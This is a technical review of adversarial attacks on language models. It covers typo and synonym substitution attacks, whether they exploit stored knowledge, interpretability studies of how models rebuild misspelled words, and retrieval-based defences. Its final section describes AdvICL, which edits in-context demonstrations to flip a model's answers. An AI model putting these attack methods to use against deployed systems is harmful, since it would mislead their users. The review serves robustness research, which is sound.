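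Some results in that paper suggest that stored examples are not the cause. Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, were about as easy to fool as deeper networks. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the data. When they enlarged the changes designed for one network, the altered images raised the other network's error rate to 43%, while random noise of the same size raised it only to 2.7%. The second network had never seen the first one's training images, so the shared weakness can't come from both having memorised the same ones.

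The other work, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), includes an overview of how attacks find the words that most influence the output and then alter them. This describes a search procedure and doesn't depend on what the model has stored. The two citations support the claim that such attacks exist and work, but the link to parametric knowledge is Yu and colleagues' own suggestion.

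### The gap between MMLU and SQuAD

If the argument is right, changes of wording should lower scores more on closed-book questions than on open-book ones, because the model has to find the answer in its weights instead of in a passage supplied with the question. Kostić and colleagues did find that synonyms lowered scores more on MMLU, which is closed-book, than on SQuAD, which is open-book.

But the rewriting could disguise the right answers in MMLU, as with "Ladder of necessities", and could not do so in SQuAD. Disguising the right answer makes a question harder whether the knowledge comes from the model's parameters or from the prompt, so the gap may have little to do with recall.

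AMEGA, the study's third benchmark, gives the model a patient's case but not the clinical guidelines, so the model needs stored medical knowledge. It also has no answer options for an attack to disguise. If the need for stored knowledge had caused the large loss on MMLU, scores on AMEGA should also have fallen sharply, but they fell by about the same proportion as on SQuAD. The comparison is rough because AMEGA's grading gives partial credit, but it suggests that the disguised answer options caused the large loss on MMLU.

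The results for grammar changes are also evidence against blaming parametric knowledge. These changes reduced scores by fewer points on MMLU than on SQuAD, so closed-book questions are not more fragile under every kind of rewording. Parametric knowledge could still be at fault if stored facts are tied to words and not to sentence structure.

Scoring also widens the gap, because F1 on SQuAD gives partial credit and accuracy on MMLU doesn't. When only exact matches count on SQuAD, the average loss from synonyms rises from 3.4 points to 4.2, still well below the loss on MMLU.

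The gap between MMLU and SQuAD is weak evidence for the argument. The simplest fix would be to rewrite the MMLU questions and leave the answer options unchanged. If performance still fell much more on MMLU than on SQuAD, the argument would gain some support.

### Knowledge of facts and memory of test items

Kostić and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may have learned the answer to a benchmark question by seeing that question during training. They suggest that a top-scoring model might be the one that has best fitted the benchmark's particular language. Such a model could do worse on a reworded question about Maslow even if it understands his theory. Memory of a test item is stored in the weights, so it counts as parametric knowledge, but it isn't the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

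*Assessing Hidden Risks of LLMs* (Ye, Ou et al., 2023) also used perturbations, in an early attempt to detect memorised benchmarks. It proposed the Relative Training Index. For each question, the tester alters each word of the accompanying passage with a probability of 10%, then 20%, and so on until the model's answer changes. The index is the average probability at which the answers change. If one answer changes at 30% and another at 90%, the index for the two is 0.6.

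A high index is meant to suggest that the model has memorised the dataset, because it keeps giving the same answers when the passages are badly damaged. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly says the opposite.) This use of the index is compatible with the argument about attacks, which treats changed answers as the sign of stored knowledge, because the two concern different parts of the prompt. A model can give a stored answer without the passage, but it needs the question to find that answer.

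The index can't distinguish memory of a test item from ordinary knowledge. One question used by Ye and colleagues is whether Antarctica is a good location for Groundhog Day, and the passage supplies facts about groundhogs and the Antarctic climate. A model could answer without the passage because the question was in its training data, or because it learned about groundhogs and Antarctica from other text. The index also measures whether answers change, not whether they are right, so a model that answered "false" to everything would appear to have memorised the whole dataset.

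Rephrased benchmarks offer a more direct check, but the results from Kostić and colleagues are hard to interpret. If some models had memorised much more of MMLU than others, rewording should have lowered their scores more and changed the rankings. The rankings hardly changed, which counts against large differences in memorisation between models, but all of them may have been trained on the questions. The changes to grammar also broke up the original sentences but lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, which suggests that memory of exact sentences adds little. However, the familiar answer options could have triggered recall of the question.

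Asking new questions about old facts makes it easier to rule out memorised items. The trial run of RedirectQA comes close to this. Pythia-12B was trained on a text collection released in 2020, and PopQA dates from 2023. The model can't have memorised PopQA's questions, so its large drop in performance under alternative names must have another cause.

### A design that could separate the explanations

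A better test would ask each question in clean and altered versions, both closed-book and open-book, and include questions about invented facts that no model can have stored. The tester could write 1,000 new questions about real people and 1,000 about invented people, such as "What is Tolvane Brisk's occupation?" Human reviewers would check every altered question as described earlier. The model would answer in its own words, so the attack would have no answer options to disguise.

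The test should alter the name in the question and leave the passage unchanged. Each passage should also describe several people with different occupations. If it described only one, the model could find the answer without using the name in the question, and altering the name would seem harmless.

The table gives invented results for four explanations. Each cell shows accuracy on clean questions and then on altered ones.

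| Explanation | Real facts, closed-book | Real facts, open-book | Invented facts, open-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses stored facts | 80% → 60% | 95% → 93% | 95% → 93% |
| The model misreads the question | 80% → 64% | 95% → 76% | 95% → 76% |
| The alteration changes the meaning | 80% → 64% | 95% → 76% | 95% → 76% |
| The model has memorised test items | 80% → 78% | 95% → 93% | 95% → 93% |

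If the altered wording keeps the model from recalling stored facts, accuracy should fall mostly on closed-book questions, which the model answers without a passage. Here the model fails to recall a quarter of the facts it could otherwise recall, so closed-book accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, but accuracy falls only slightly when the answer is in the passage.

If the model misreads the question, giving it a passage doesn't help. In the example, the model misreads one in five altered questions and gets all of those wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 64% closed-book and from 95% to 76% open-book. The open-book loss is larger in percentage points (19 compared with 16), but both losses are a fifth of the original score. The tester should therefore compare proportional losses as well as percentage-point losses.

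This design can't separate a change of meaning from a misreading, because both give the same results, so the human check has to come first.

Memorised test items should make little difference here because the questions are new. To check for memorisation, the tester would add published benchmark questions about the same facts. If the attacks lowered accuracy on the published questions from 90% to 70% but barely changed accuracy on the new ones, the likely cause would be that the model had memorised the published questions.

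The invented facts show whether open-book answers come from the passage. If altering the questions lowers accuracy much more for invented people than for real people, the model is probably using stored knowledge to answer some of the questions about real people. Current models seem to follow the passage when it gives an answer. When Wang and Song gave three models texts that contradicted what the models knew about public figures, none ever gave the remembered answer under the standard instructions.

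The same three models claimed to recognise between 5.1% and 19.9% of the invented names in that study. The tester should therefore ask the questions about invented names closed-book too, to see how often the model guesses correctly.

Real results would probably be mixed. Suppose altered questions lose 25% of their original score closed-book and 10% open-book. If misreading is equally common in both conditions, it accounts for the 10%. The share m of the remaining answers lost through missed recall is then given by

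0.75 = 0.90 × (1 − m)

so m is about 17%. With 1,000 questions, the difference between the closed-book and open-book losses would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, if a quarter of closed-book answers and a twentieth of open-book answers flip. That is precise enough to tell the first two rows of the table apart.

### How the design could still mislead

The assumption that misreading is equally common in both conditions is doubtful, because a passage can supply the correct spelling as well as the answer. A model given "Covaleski" in the question and "Coveleski" in the passage can identify the person. Misreading may therefore be more common in the closed-book condition. If so, the 17% estimate for missed recall is too high.

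Adding a passage that names Coveleski but doesn't give his occupation would show how much the correct spelling helps by itself. The tester can also ask the model, in a separate prompt, to rewrite the altered question in standard English. If the model restores the right name but still answers "actor", misreading is a less likely explanation for the error. The model may still recover the name only when asked to and not while answering, and evidence from inside the model may help test for this.

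Ceiling effects are another danger, because open-book questions are often very easy. Suppose an alteration cuts closed-book accuracy from 80% to 60%. The odds of a right answer fall from 4 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which multiplies them by 0.375. If clean open-book accuracy is 98%, the same reduction in the odds lowers it only to 94.8%:

49 to 1 × 0.375 = 18.4 to 1

The alteration had exactly the same effect on the odds in both conditions, so the difference between a 20-point closed-book loss and an open-book loss of about 3 points is not strong evidence for missed recall. The tester can avoid this problem by making the passages longer, or adding more people with similar names, until clean accuracy is about the same open-book and closed-book.

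Choosing only questions that the model first answers correctly creates a different bias, because some of those answers may be lucky guesses. Suppose 100 of 800 right answers were guesses with a one-in-four chance of success. If the same questions were asked again in another clean wording, the model would get about 75 of those 100 wrong, a loss of 9% of the 800 without any harmful alteration. The tester should use one clean wording to choose the questions and a different one to measure clean accuracy.

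## Tracing the failure inside the model

When Pythia-12B answers "actor" to a question about Stan Covaleski, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to identify him or identified him but failed to recall his occupation. Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal calculations, alter them and look for where the error arises.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates in two steps. First, attention, which consists of several units called heads, brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. When a word is split into several tokens, the model has the whole word only at the last one.

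### How a typo and a synonym arrive

In the word-finding task that Tsuji and colleagues used, the model reads a definition such as "a young swan" and should answer "cygnet". They prepared three versions of each definition:

| Version | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | a young swan | a / young / swan |
| Typo | a youneg swan | a / you / neg / swan |
| Split | a young swan | a / y / oung / swan |

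The split version breaks the same word into more tokens, as the typo does, but keeps its spelling. This helps separate the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the extra tokens.

A common synonym is usually a single token, so the model doesn't have to reassemble the word from pieces. If the substitution changes the answer, the failure more likely occurs later, when the model combines the word with its context or uses what it has stored about the word. But tokenisers also split many correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury", and reports that models generally do better on inputs with no split words. In a few cases, replacing a split word with an unsplit synonym improved the result. Split words tend to be rarer, so the inputs containing them may be harder for other reasons. Still, an attack that uses unusual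 synonyms may cause some of the same problems as a typo.

### Rebuilding the word

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models reassemble broken words. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as single tokens and split them at random, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the hidden state of the last piece with the vectors that represent whole tokens at the model's input. If the closest vector belonged to "cats", they counted the word as recovered. They repeated the test with words they had misspelled by swapping, deleting or adding letters.

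| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word, split at random | More than 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelled word | About 40% | 66% |

Misspelling a word therefore seems to do more harm than splitting it into pieces, although the two sets of words may have differed in how many pieces they had. The model may still be able to use a word that fails this test, because it could represent the word in some other form.

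Kaplan and colleagues also examined how the model rebuilds a split word. The last token of the word attends to the word's other pieces more than usual in layers 1 and 2, and less than usual in later layers. In 85% of the words they examined, a feed-forward network added the full word to the hidden state before the word became recoverable there. They conclude that the weights contain an inner lexicon, larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary, from which the model retrieves words. On this account, even reading "youneg" as "young" uses parametric knowledge, in the broad sense that includes spelling.

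Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely with activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of the model into another and measures the effect. Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last tokens are identical, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from "po" or "err". Copying the attention output of the model's second layer from successful runs into failed ones closed 53% of the gap between them. When the words shared their first piece, as with "fo / lder" and "fo / od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. In all twelve models they tested, Busigin and Pinter found that attention passes along information about the earlier pieces and the feed-forward network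 combines it with the last piece.

They disagree with Kaplan and colleagues that the feed-forward network looks words up. When they gradually raised the network's output from zero to its normal strength, the rebuilt word improved smoothly, without the sudden step they would expect if the network were fetching a stored entry. On either account, rebuilding the word depends on what the weights contain.

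Where a word is split can matter more than how many pieces it is split into. Llama-2-7B predicted almost the same next words after "ad / vanced" as after the intact "advanced", but after "advance / d" it continued as though "d" were the start of a new word. A typo can put the split anywhere, which may be one reason some typos are harmless and others change the answer. However, Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as single tokens, and most names do not.

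In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs the rebuilt word to answer, which the experiments above don't show. They gave three models correctly spelled questions with one token per character, then removed from the hidden states the component that corresponded to each original token. Accuracy fell substantially if the removal began in the early layers and very little if it began late. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word in early layers also lowered accuracy. The models evidently relied on the rebuilt words in their early layers.

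However, the share of original tokens a model recovered was a poor predictor of robustness across model families. On a set of easy school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the original tokens but lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered up to 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Within a family, models that recovered more in the early layers were generally more robust, but Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

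### Broken tokens with the spelling intact

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured how much broken tokenisation reduces performance on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They too gave the models one token per character.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 3% |
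| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 16% |

The larger models lost little accuracy even though every word in the problem was broken into pieces. A few typos break far fewer words, so when typos seriously hurt a large model's performance, the loss of familiar tokens is probably not the main cause. Missing letters and misleading fragments, such as the "you" in "youneg", are more likely causes.

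The models did not mention the odd tokenisation or write the problem out again before solving it, so any repair happened inside the layers. With noisier text, models did some of the repair in their written answers. Zhuo and colleagues added stray characters throughout the problems, which disrupts the text much more than ordinary typos do. Qwen3-30B, with its thinking mode off, wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67.3% of its responses, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 5%.

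| What Qwen3-30B wrote | Share of responses | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean version | 22.4% | 93% |
| A faulty clean version | 44.9% | 28% |
| No clean version | 32.7% | 33% |

Changing the instructions gives better evidence that rewriting helps than the 93% figure does, because the model may have rewritten accurately only the problems it could already read. When the prompt told Qwen3-30B to remove the noise first, the share of responses with an accurate clean version rose to 82.2%, and accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. With one worked example in the prompt, accuracy reached 78.8%.

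Even the explicit rewriting seems to depend on an implicit clean-up, in which the model recognises a word before writing it. The model wrote "the" as a single token, even when the worked example spelled out its response character by character. Skipping the stray characters and copying the rest one at a time should have produced three tokens. Zhuo and colleagues also found that some attention heads in Qwen3-14B drew mainly on the genuine characters.

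Another of their arguments for implicit clean-up is weaker. Adding irrelevant background to the noisy problems lowered accuracy from 43.4% to as little as 5.2%, while clean problems with the same background lost little accuracy. They reason that a fixed rule for skipping noise would work equally well at any length. But a model that applied the rule imperfectly would also make more mistakes in a longer text.

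Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared typos with retokenisation, which splits the same text into different tokens. In OLMo-2-7B, both changes shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt. These shifts shrank over training in every layer examined except the last, so the model seems to have learned to compensate for both.

On a set of programming tasks, the fully trained model failed more often with retokenised prompts than with misspelled ones. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that typos do more than change token boundaries. That may be true, but the retokenised prompts were also longer, so retokenisation may have broken more words. The gap Kaplan and colleagues found between split and misspelled words is better evidence that spelling has its own effect.

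### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that respond to the misspelling itself. A neuron, in this context, is one unit of a feed-forward network, and its activation is the strength of its output. They averaged each neuron's activation over the altered words and the answer, then calculated

typo score = activation on typos − the larger of its activations on clean and split text

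Subtracting the split-text activation removes neurons that respond only to extra tokens. The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and examined ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. The Gemma 2 models also had many in the early layers, while the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had many in the late layers. Tsuji and colleagues interpret this using earlier research, which suggests that early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and late layers turn the result back into tokens. Both can therefore repair a typo using nearby tokens, while middle layers use the wider context. For "youneg", that context would include "swan", which makes "young" a plausible reading.

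Gemma 2 had more typo neurons about 20% to 40% of the way through the model for definitions it still solved despite a typo than for definitions it no longer solved. In the two larger Gemma models, the unsolved definitions had more typo neurons in the earliest layers. A strong response in those layers may therefore result from the damage the typo causes rather than help repair it.

They also set the output of the typo neurons to zero, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random neurons. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo.

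| Model | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100%, 86% | 98%, 87% | 84%, 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100%, 95% | 98%, 94% | 96%, 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100%, 94% | 99%, 93% | 83%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100%, 96% | 99%, 96% | 93%, 85% |

Typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they also matter for clean text. If their main job were to repair typos, switching them off should widen the gap between clean and misspelled definitions. Measured in points, the gap widened in only three of the ten models, all from the Qwen family. It stayed the same in one and narrowed in six. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also handle general features of grammar and word form. That explanation fits the results better than a dedicated repair mechanism does. The comparison with random neurons was also lenient, because neurons chosen for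 responding strongly to something are probably more active than average.

The evidence for typo heads is weaker. Tsuji and colleagues selected the 1.5% of attention heads whose spread of attention changed most when the input contained a typo. These heads mostly spread their attention more widely, which suggests that they use context from the whole definition. But in Gemma 2 27B, switching them off lowered accuracy on typo-free inputs to 69%, while switching off random heads lowered it further, to 35%. In the Llama models, switching off either set left accuracy at 18% or below, so the comparison is uninformative about typos. The typo heads mattered more than random ones only in some of the smaller models.

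Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish parts of the model that repair typos from parts that typos disrupt. One of the attention heads it selected in Gemma 2 9B normally detects sentence boundaries, and they judge that typos had disrupted it. They also ran each experiment only once, on a single task.

### Comparing typos with synonyms

Chan and colleagues, in the same September 2026 study that compared searched and random token replacements, applied six kinds of random change to Wikipedia text. They measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher when the model finds each token harder to predict from the tokens before it:

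NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. The results for the smallest GPT-2 model were:

| Rate of change | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.917 | 3.917 |
| 5% | 5.908 | 4.212 |
| 30% | 7.194 | 5.427 |

An NLL of 3.917 means the model gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 50. At the 5% rate, this probability fell to about 1 in 370 with typos and 1 in 67 with synonyms.

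Typos look far more harmful than synonyms partly because the typo rate applies to each character and the synonym rate to each word. At a 5% typo rate, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one typo (1 − 0.95⁵). Comparing typos at 5% with synonyms at nearly 30% is fairer, and reduces the difference in NLL from 1.7 to about 0.5.

The measure also penalizes typos directly. The model seems to be scored on predicting the altered text, including its misspellings, according to the definition in the paper's appendix. It could therefore interpret "recomemnd" correctly and still assign that spelling a low probability. The score can also improve when the text gets worse. Raising the typo rate from 30% to 50% lowered the NLL slightly, from 7.194 to 6.963, although the text had surely become harder to understand. This is probably because badly damaged text breaks into short, common tokens, which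 are easier to predict one at a time.

The four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models responded similarly at the 5% rate. The average rise in NLL over clean text differed between the families by about 0.10 for typos and 0.02 for synonyms. This comparison is still rough, because the families use different tokenisers and NLL is averaged per token.

Chan and colleagues also compared the hidden states for clean and altered text, but warn that changes in tokenisation confound the comparison. If a typo turns "a / young / swan" into "a / you / neg / swan", the third token changes from "swan" to "neg". A position-by-position comparison would then show a large internal change, even if the model represented "swan" identically in both texts. The researchers cut both texts to 128 tokens, which makes the lengths equal but doesn't line up the words. Synonyms can cause the same problem if they take up a different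 number of tokens from the original words. Chan and colleagues therefore limited their activation patching to changes that keep the number of tokens fixed, which ruled out both typos and synonyms.

### Where a misspelled name would interrupt recall

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise the usual account of how a model completes a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is":

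1. Attention in the early layers gathers the tokens of the name into its last token.
2. Feed-forward networks add stored facts about the person to that token's hidden state.
3. At the end of the prompt, attention extracts the fact that the sentence asks for, and the model answers "German".

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified account of how stored facts enter a model's computation. Suppose one unit in a feed-forward network becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and a strong weight connects it to a unit for "in San Francisco". Whenever the bridge unit is active, it also activates the location unit.

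A misspelling would most plausibly disrupt the step in which the model combines the pieces of a name. If the pieces of "Covaleski" don't combine into the state that normally represents Stan Coveleski, nothing activates the weights that hold his occupation, and the model fails to recall the fact because it misread the name. The later steps can also fail on their own. Calderon and colleagues found that models fail to recall some encoded facts even when the question contains no typo.

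The facts become available in the model's early layers. Hochman and colleagues froze the name's hidden state after each layer in turn to find the earliest layer from which the model could still answer correctly. On average, this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also points to an early stage in models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In that study, the only single component with a large effect on recall was the first attention layer, acting on the subject's tokens.

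This timing could matter for typos. If the model's middle layers identify the intended name from the wider context, they may do so only after the layers that usually supply the facts have run. The model might still recall the fact another way, since Hochman and colleagues found an alternative route for about 80% of the facts, typically through deeper layers. But they found these routes by intervening in the model and don't know whether it uses them in normal operation. None of these studies tested recall with misspelled names, so this explanation is a conjecture.

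Activation patching could test whether a misspelled name keeps a model from identifying the person. The tester would run the model on "The occupation of Stan Coveleski is" and on the same prompt with "Covaleski", then copy the hidden state of the name's last token from the correctly spelled run into the misspelled one, one layer at a time. If a state from a layer before the occupation becomes available restores "baseball player", the misspelling had kept the model from identifying him. Success with a state from a later layer is weaker evidence, because that state may already contain the occupation. As a control, the tester should copy in the state for another person's name, which ought to produce that person's occupation.

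A negative result would be harder to interpret. In about 15% of the routes that Hochman and colleagues traced, information about the name had to reach later tokens in the first layer, before any such copying would take effect. Checking whether the name can be decoded from the hidden state would not help much either. Along the routes the models normally used, Hochman and colleagues could decode the full name in only 12.9% of cases for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen, although the models had answered correctly. Switching off a component has a similar weakness, because a backup route may hide the model's normal use of that component.

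The studies of internal processing described here, except those by Tsuji and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues, mostly used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models rebuild broken words more reliably, so their remaining failures may occur at a different stage.

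## Repeating the test with retrieved examples

If attacks succeed because a model relies on knowledge stored in its parameters, they should succeed less often when the prompt contains relevant material. Yu and colleagues tested this by attacking LLaMA-2-7B on six classification datasets, first with eight labelled examples drawn at random from the training data, then with eight chosen for their similarity to the test input.

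SST-2, MR and CR are the three sets of reviews, RTE and MNLI ask whether one text follows from another, and in TREC the model sorts questions into six types, such as those asking for a number or a place. Three search tools, called retrievers, chose the similar examples:

- BM25 looks for training examples that share words with the test input and gives rare words more weight.
- SBERT turns each text into a list of numbers and picks the examples whose lists are closest.
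- Instructor works like SBERT but also takes a written instruction describing the task.

### How large the gain is

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

| Dataset | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.8% | 48.9% | 40.8% | 43.2% |
| RTE | 85.3% | 74.1% | 88.2% | 82.5% |
| MR | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
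| CR | 53.0% | 47.4% | 49.7% | 42.6% |
| MNLI | 55.8% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| TREC | 59.7% | 52.6% | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| Mean | 59.0% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.1% |

The main result is the difference between the first and last columns, where the unrounded mean falls by 4.87 percentage points, from 58.98% to 54.11%. Instructor is the best of the three retrievers, but the other two are within a percentage point of it. Under attack, the model answers 33.4% of inputs correctly with random demonstrations and 38.7% with Instructor's, so it still fails on most inputs.

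The gain varies widely across datasets and retrievers. SBERT cuts the attack success rate by 14 points on TREC, but no retriever makes a real difference on MR. On RTE, SBERT makes the attacks slightly more successful, while BM25 makes them much less successful. No retriever is best on every dataset, and the results show no pattern that a tester could have used to choose one in advance.

Some of the differences may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the random condition with three different draws of demonstrations, and on TREC the accuracy under each attack varied by 6 or 7 points either way. They ran each retriever only once, because a retriever always picks the same demonstrations for the same input.

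The number of demonstrations gives better evidence that retrieval does something. Yu and colleagues also report accuracy with two, four and sixteen demonstrations, from which the same averages follow:

| Demonstrations | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.6% | 65.4% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 59.0% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 57.9% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 52.7% |

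Adding random demonstrations hardly helps, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for typos. Adding similar ones does help, and all three retrievers show it. But with only two demonstrations, retrieval has no clear advantage, and BM25 does worse than chance selection. (Two of the BM25 results on CR are exactly 0% accuracy and look like errors, but leaving CR out doesn't change this.)

The gain also depends on the attack. With eight demonstrations, Instructor lowers the average attack success rate by 3.5 points for TextBugger, 3.2 for TextFooler and 7.9 for BERT-Attack. People also judged BERT-Attack's replacements more harshly than TextFooler's. If an altered text no longer means what it did, demonstrations that carry the original label can still steer the model to the answer scored as correct. Part of the gain may therefore come from those labels rather than from understanding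 the altered text.

### kNN-ICL

Yu and colleagues tested a third way of using training examples, kNN-ICL, which compares the model's outputs instead of the texts. It works as follows:

1. Put each training example into a prompt after one demonstration per label, and store the model's probabilities for the next token along with the example's label.
2. Do the same with the test input.
3. Find the m stored examples whose probabilities are closest to those for the test input.
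4. Combine the model's own prediction with a vote among those m neighbours.

The measure of distance in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

D(test, i) = Σ p(v | test prompt) × log [p(v | test prompt) / p(v | prompt i)]

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. The final answer is the label y with the highest value of

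(1 − α) × p(y | P; θ) + α × (share of the m neighbours with label y)

The published formula multiplies the count of neighbours by an unexplained factor. The version above assumes that this factor is meant to turn the count into a share. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2, so the vote has a quarter of the weight of the model's own prediction.

Suppose that, in a task with two labels, an attack lowers the probability of the correct label, "positive", to 0.40, and all four neighbours are positive. The score for "positive" is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, so the vote corrects the answer. If only three of the four are positive, the score is 0.47 and the answer stays wrong. If the model's probability for the correct label drops below 0.375, even a unanimous vote can't correct the answer. The attack can also skew the vote, because the method finds the neighbours from the model's response to the altered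 text.

Unsurprisingly, then, kNN-ICL didn't help. Its mean ASR was 61.4%, compared with 59.0% for random demonstrations. The difference comes entirely from CR, where the detailed results give an accuracy of exactly 29.4% under all three attacks, whatever the number of demonstrations. This repeated figure looks like a mistake. Without CR, both methods have a mean ASR of about 60%.

### What similar examples might supply

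Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieved demonstrations add contextual knowledge and make the prediction less noisy. They didn't measure prediction noise, which would have meant giving the model many harmless variants of the same input and counting how often its answer changed. Several other explanations also fit the results.

According to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), demonstrations show a model not only which answer goes with which input but also the possible labels, the prompt format and the kind of text to expect. None of this is factual knowledge. Random demonstrations convey most of this additional information too, so it can explain the gap between random and retrieved examples only where random ones convey it poorly. On TREC, for example, eight random demonstrations would include all six labels only about 11% of the time if the labels were equally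 common.

Retrieved examples may also reveal the label. A question that resembles "What is Shakespeare's nickname?" will probably have the same type, so a model could do well on TREC by copying the most common label in its prompt. Results from one of the attacks described below support this explanation. The attack swaps labels between demonstrations but must keep the number of each label the same, so it can't change anything if all eight retrieved examples have the same label. On TREC, its ASR was 40.6% against random demonstrations and only 3.4% to 10.0% against retrieved ones.

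On RTE, the examples can be even closer to the test input. One test item asks whether "proceeds go to hepburn's family", and the first retrieved demonstration contains the same statement, a passage with almost the same content, and the answer "true". In the earlier maglev example, every demonstration printed by Yu and colleagues contains the statement "maglev is commercially used", so the original wording appears just above the altered "maglev is commercially utilize". This fits their suggestion if contextual knowledge includes vocabulary. But the prompt then restores the original wording, which doesn't show that the attack had blocked access to a stored fact.

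A tester can distinguish between these accounts by adding two controls to the experiment. The first is a baseline that ignores the test input and answers with the most common label among the retrieved examples. If it does nearly as well under attack as the model, the gain from retrieval comes from the labels. The second is to retrieve an equal number of similar examples for each label. Any remaining gain must come from the wording of the examples, because their labels no longer favour one answer.

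Copying also causes errors when the nearest example is the wrong one to copy. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes translation models trained with similar examples in their prompts. When the examples were unrelated to the new sentence, the models sometimes reproduced an example translation word for word. For reasoning, *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) compared similar and random worked examples on the GSM8K mathematics problems and found that the similar ones weren't reliably better and sometimes lowered accuracy considerably.

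### Which text the retriever received

A deployed system receives only the altered text and has to use it to retrieve demonstrations. In an experiment, the tester also has the original text and could retrieve with that instead, but this would give the model help that no deployed system could provide.

Yu and colleagues don't say whether they retrieved demonstrations with the original test input or the attacked one, and the instructions published with their code, *adv-retreival-icl* (2024), don't settle the question. The examples in the paper's appendix show the same demonstrations before and after each attack on the test input, which suggests that the researchers retrieved once, with the original. However, the attacks in those examples changed a short statement but not the passage, so a second retrieval might have returned the same demonstrations anyway.

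The choice could make a noticeable difference. Qiu and colleagues measured how much small edits change BM25's eight best matches. The matches before and after the edit overlapped by 93% for film reviews with a negation added, and by 82% to 85% for logic and mathematics problems with distracting details. Attacks may disturb retrieval more than these edits did, because they target the most informative words, which are often the ones a retriever relies on.

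If Yu and colleagues retrieved examples using the original text, their results probably overstate the benefit. A repeat of the test should run the retriever again on every altered version the search tries, so that the attack can succeed by misleading the retriever as well as the model, as it could in practice.

### Attacks on the demonstrations

Demonstrations also give an attacker more text to alter. For instance, a company that builds its example pool from public reviews lets strangers write part of its prompts.

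*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvICL, an attack of this kind. It makes TextBugger-style edits to the demonstrations but not to the test input, and keeps each edited demonstration above a threshold of similarity to its original. In one case, LLaMA-7B classified an article about a footballer as "Athlete" with a probability of 89% when the demonstrations were clean. It chose "Artist" after edits that included changing "River" to "Rievr" in a demonstration about a Romanian river.

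The attack succeeded more often with more demonstrations. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia articles, AdvICL's success rate against LLaMA-7B rose from 59.4% with one demonstration to 97.7% with eight. Annotators checked the coherence, grammar and fluency of successful attacks on this model and accepted 88% to 96% of them, depending on the dataset and the number of demonstrations.

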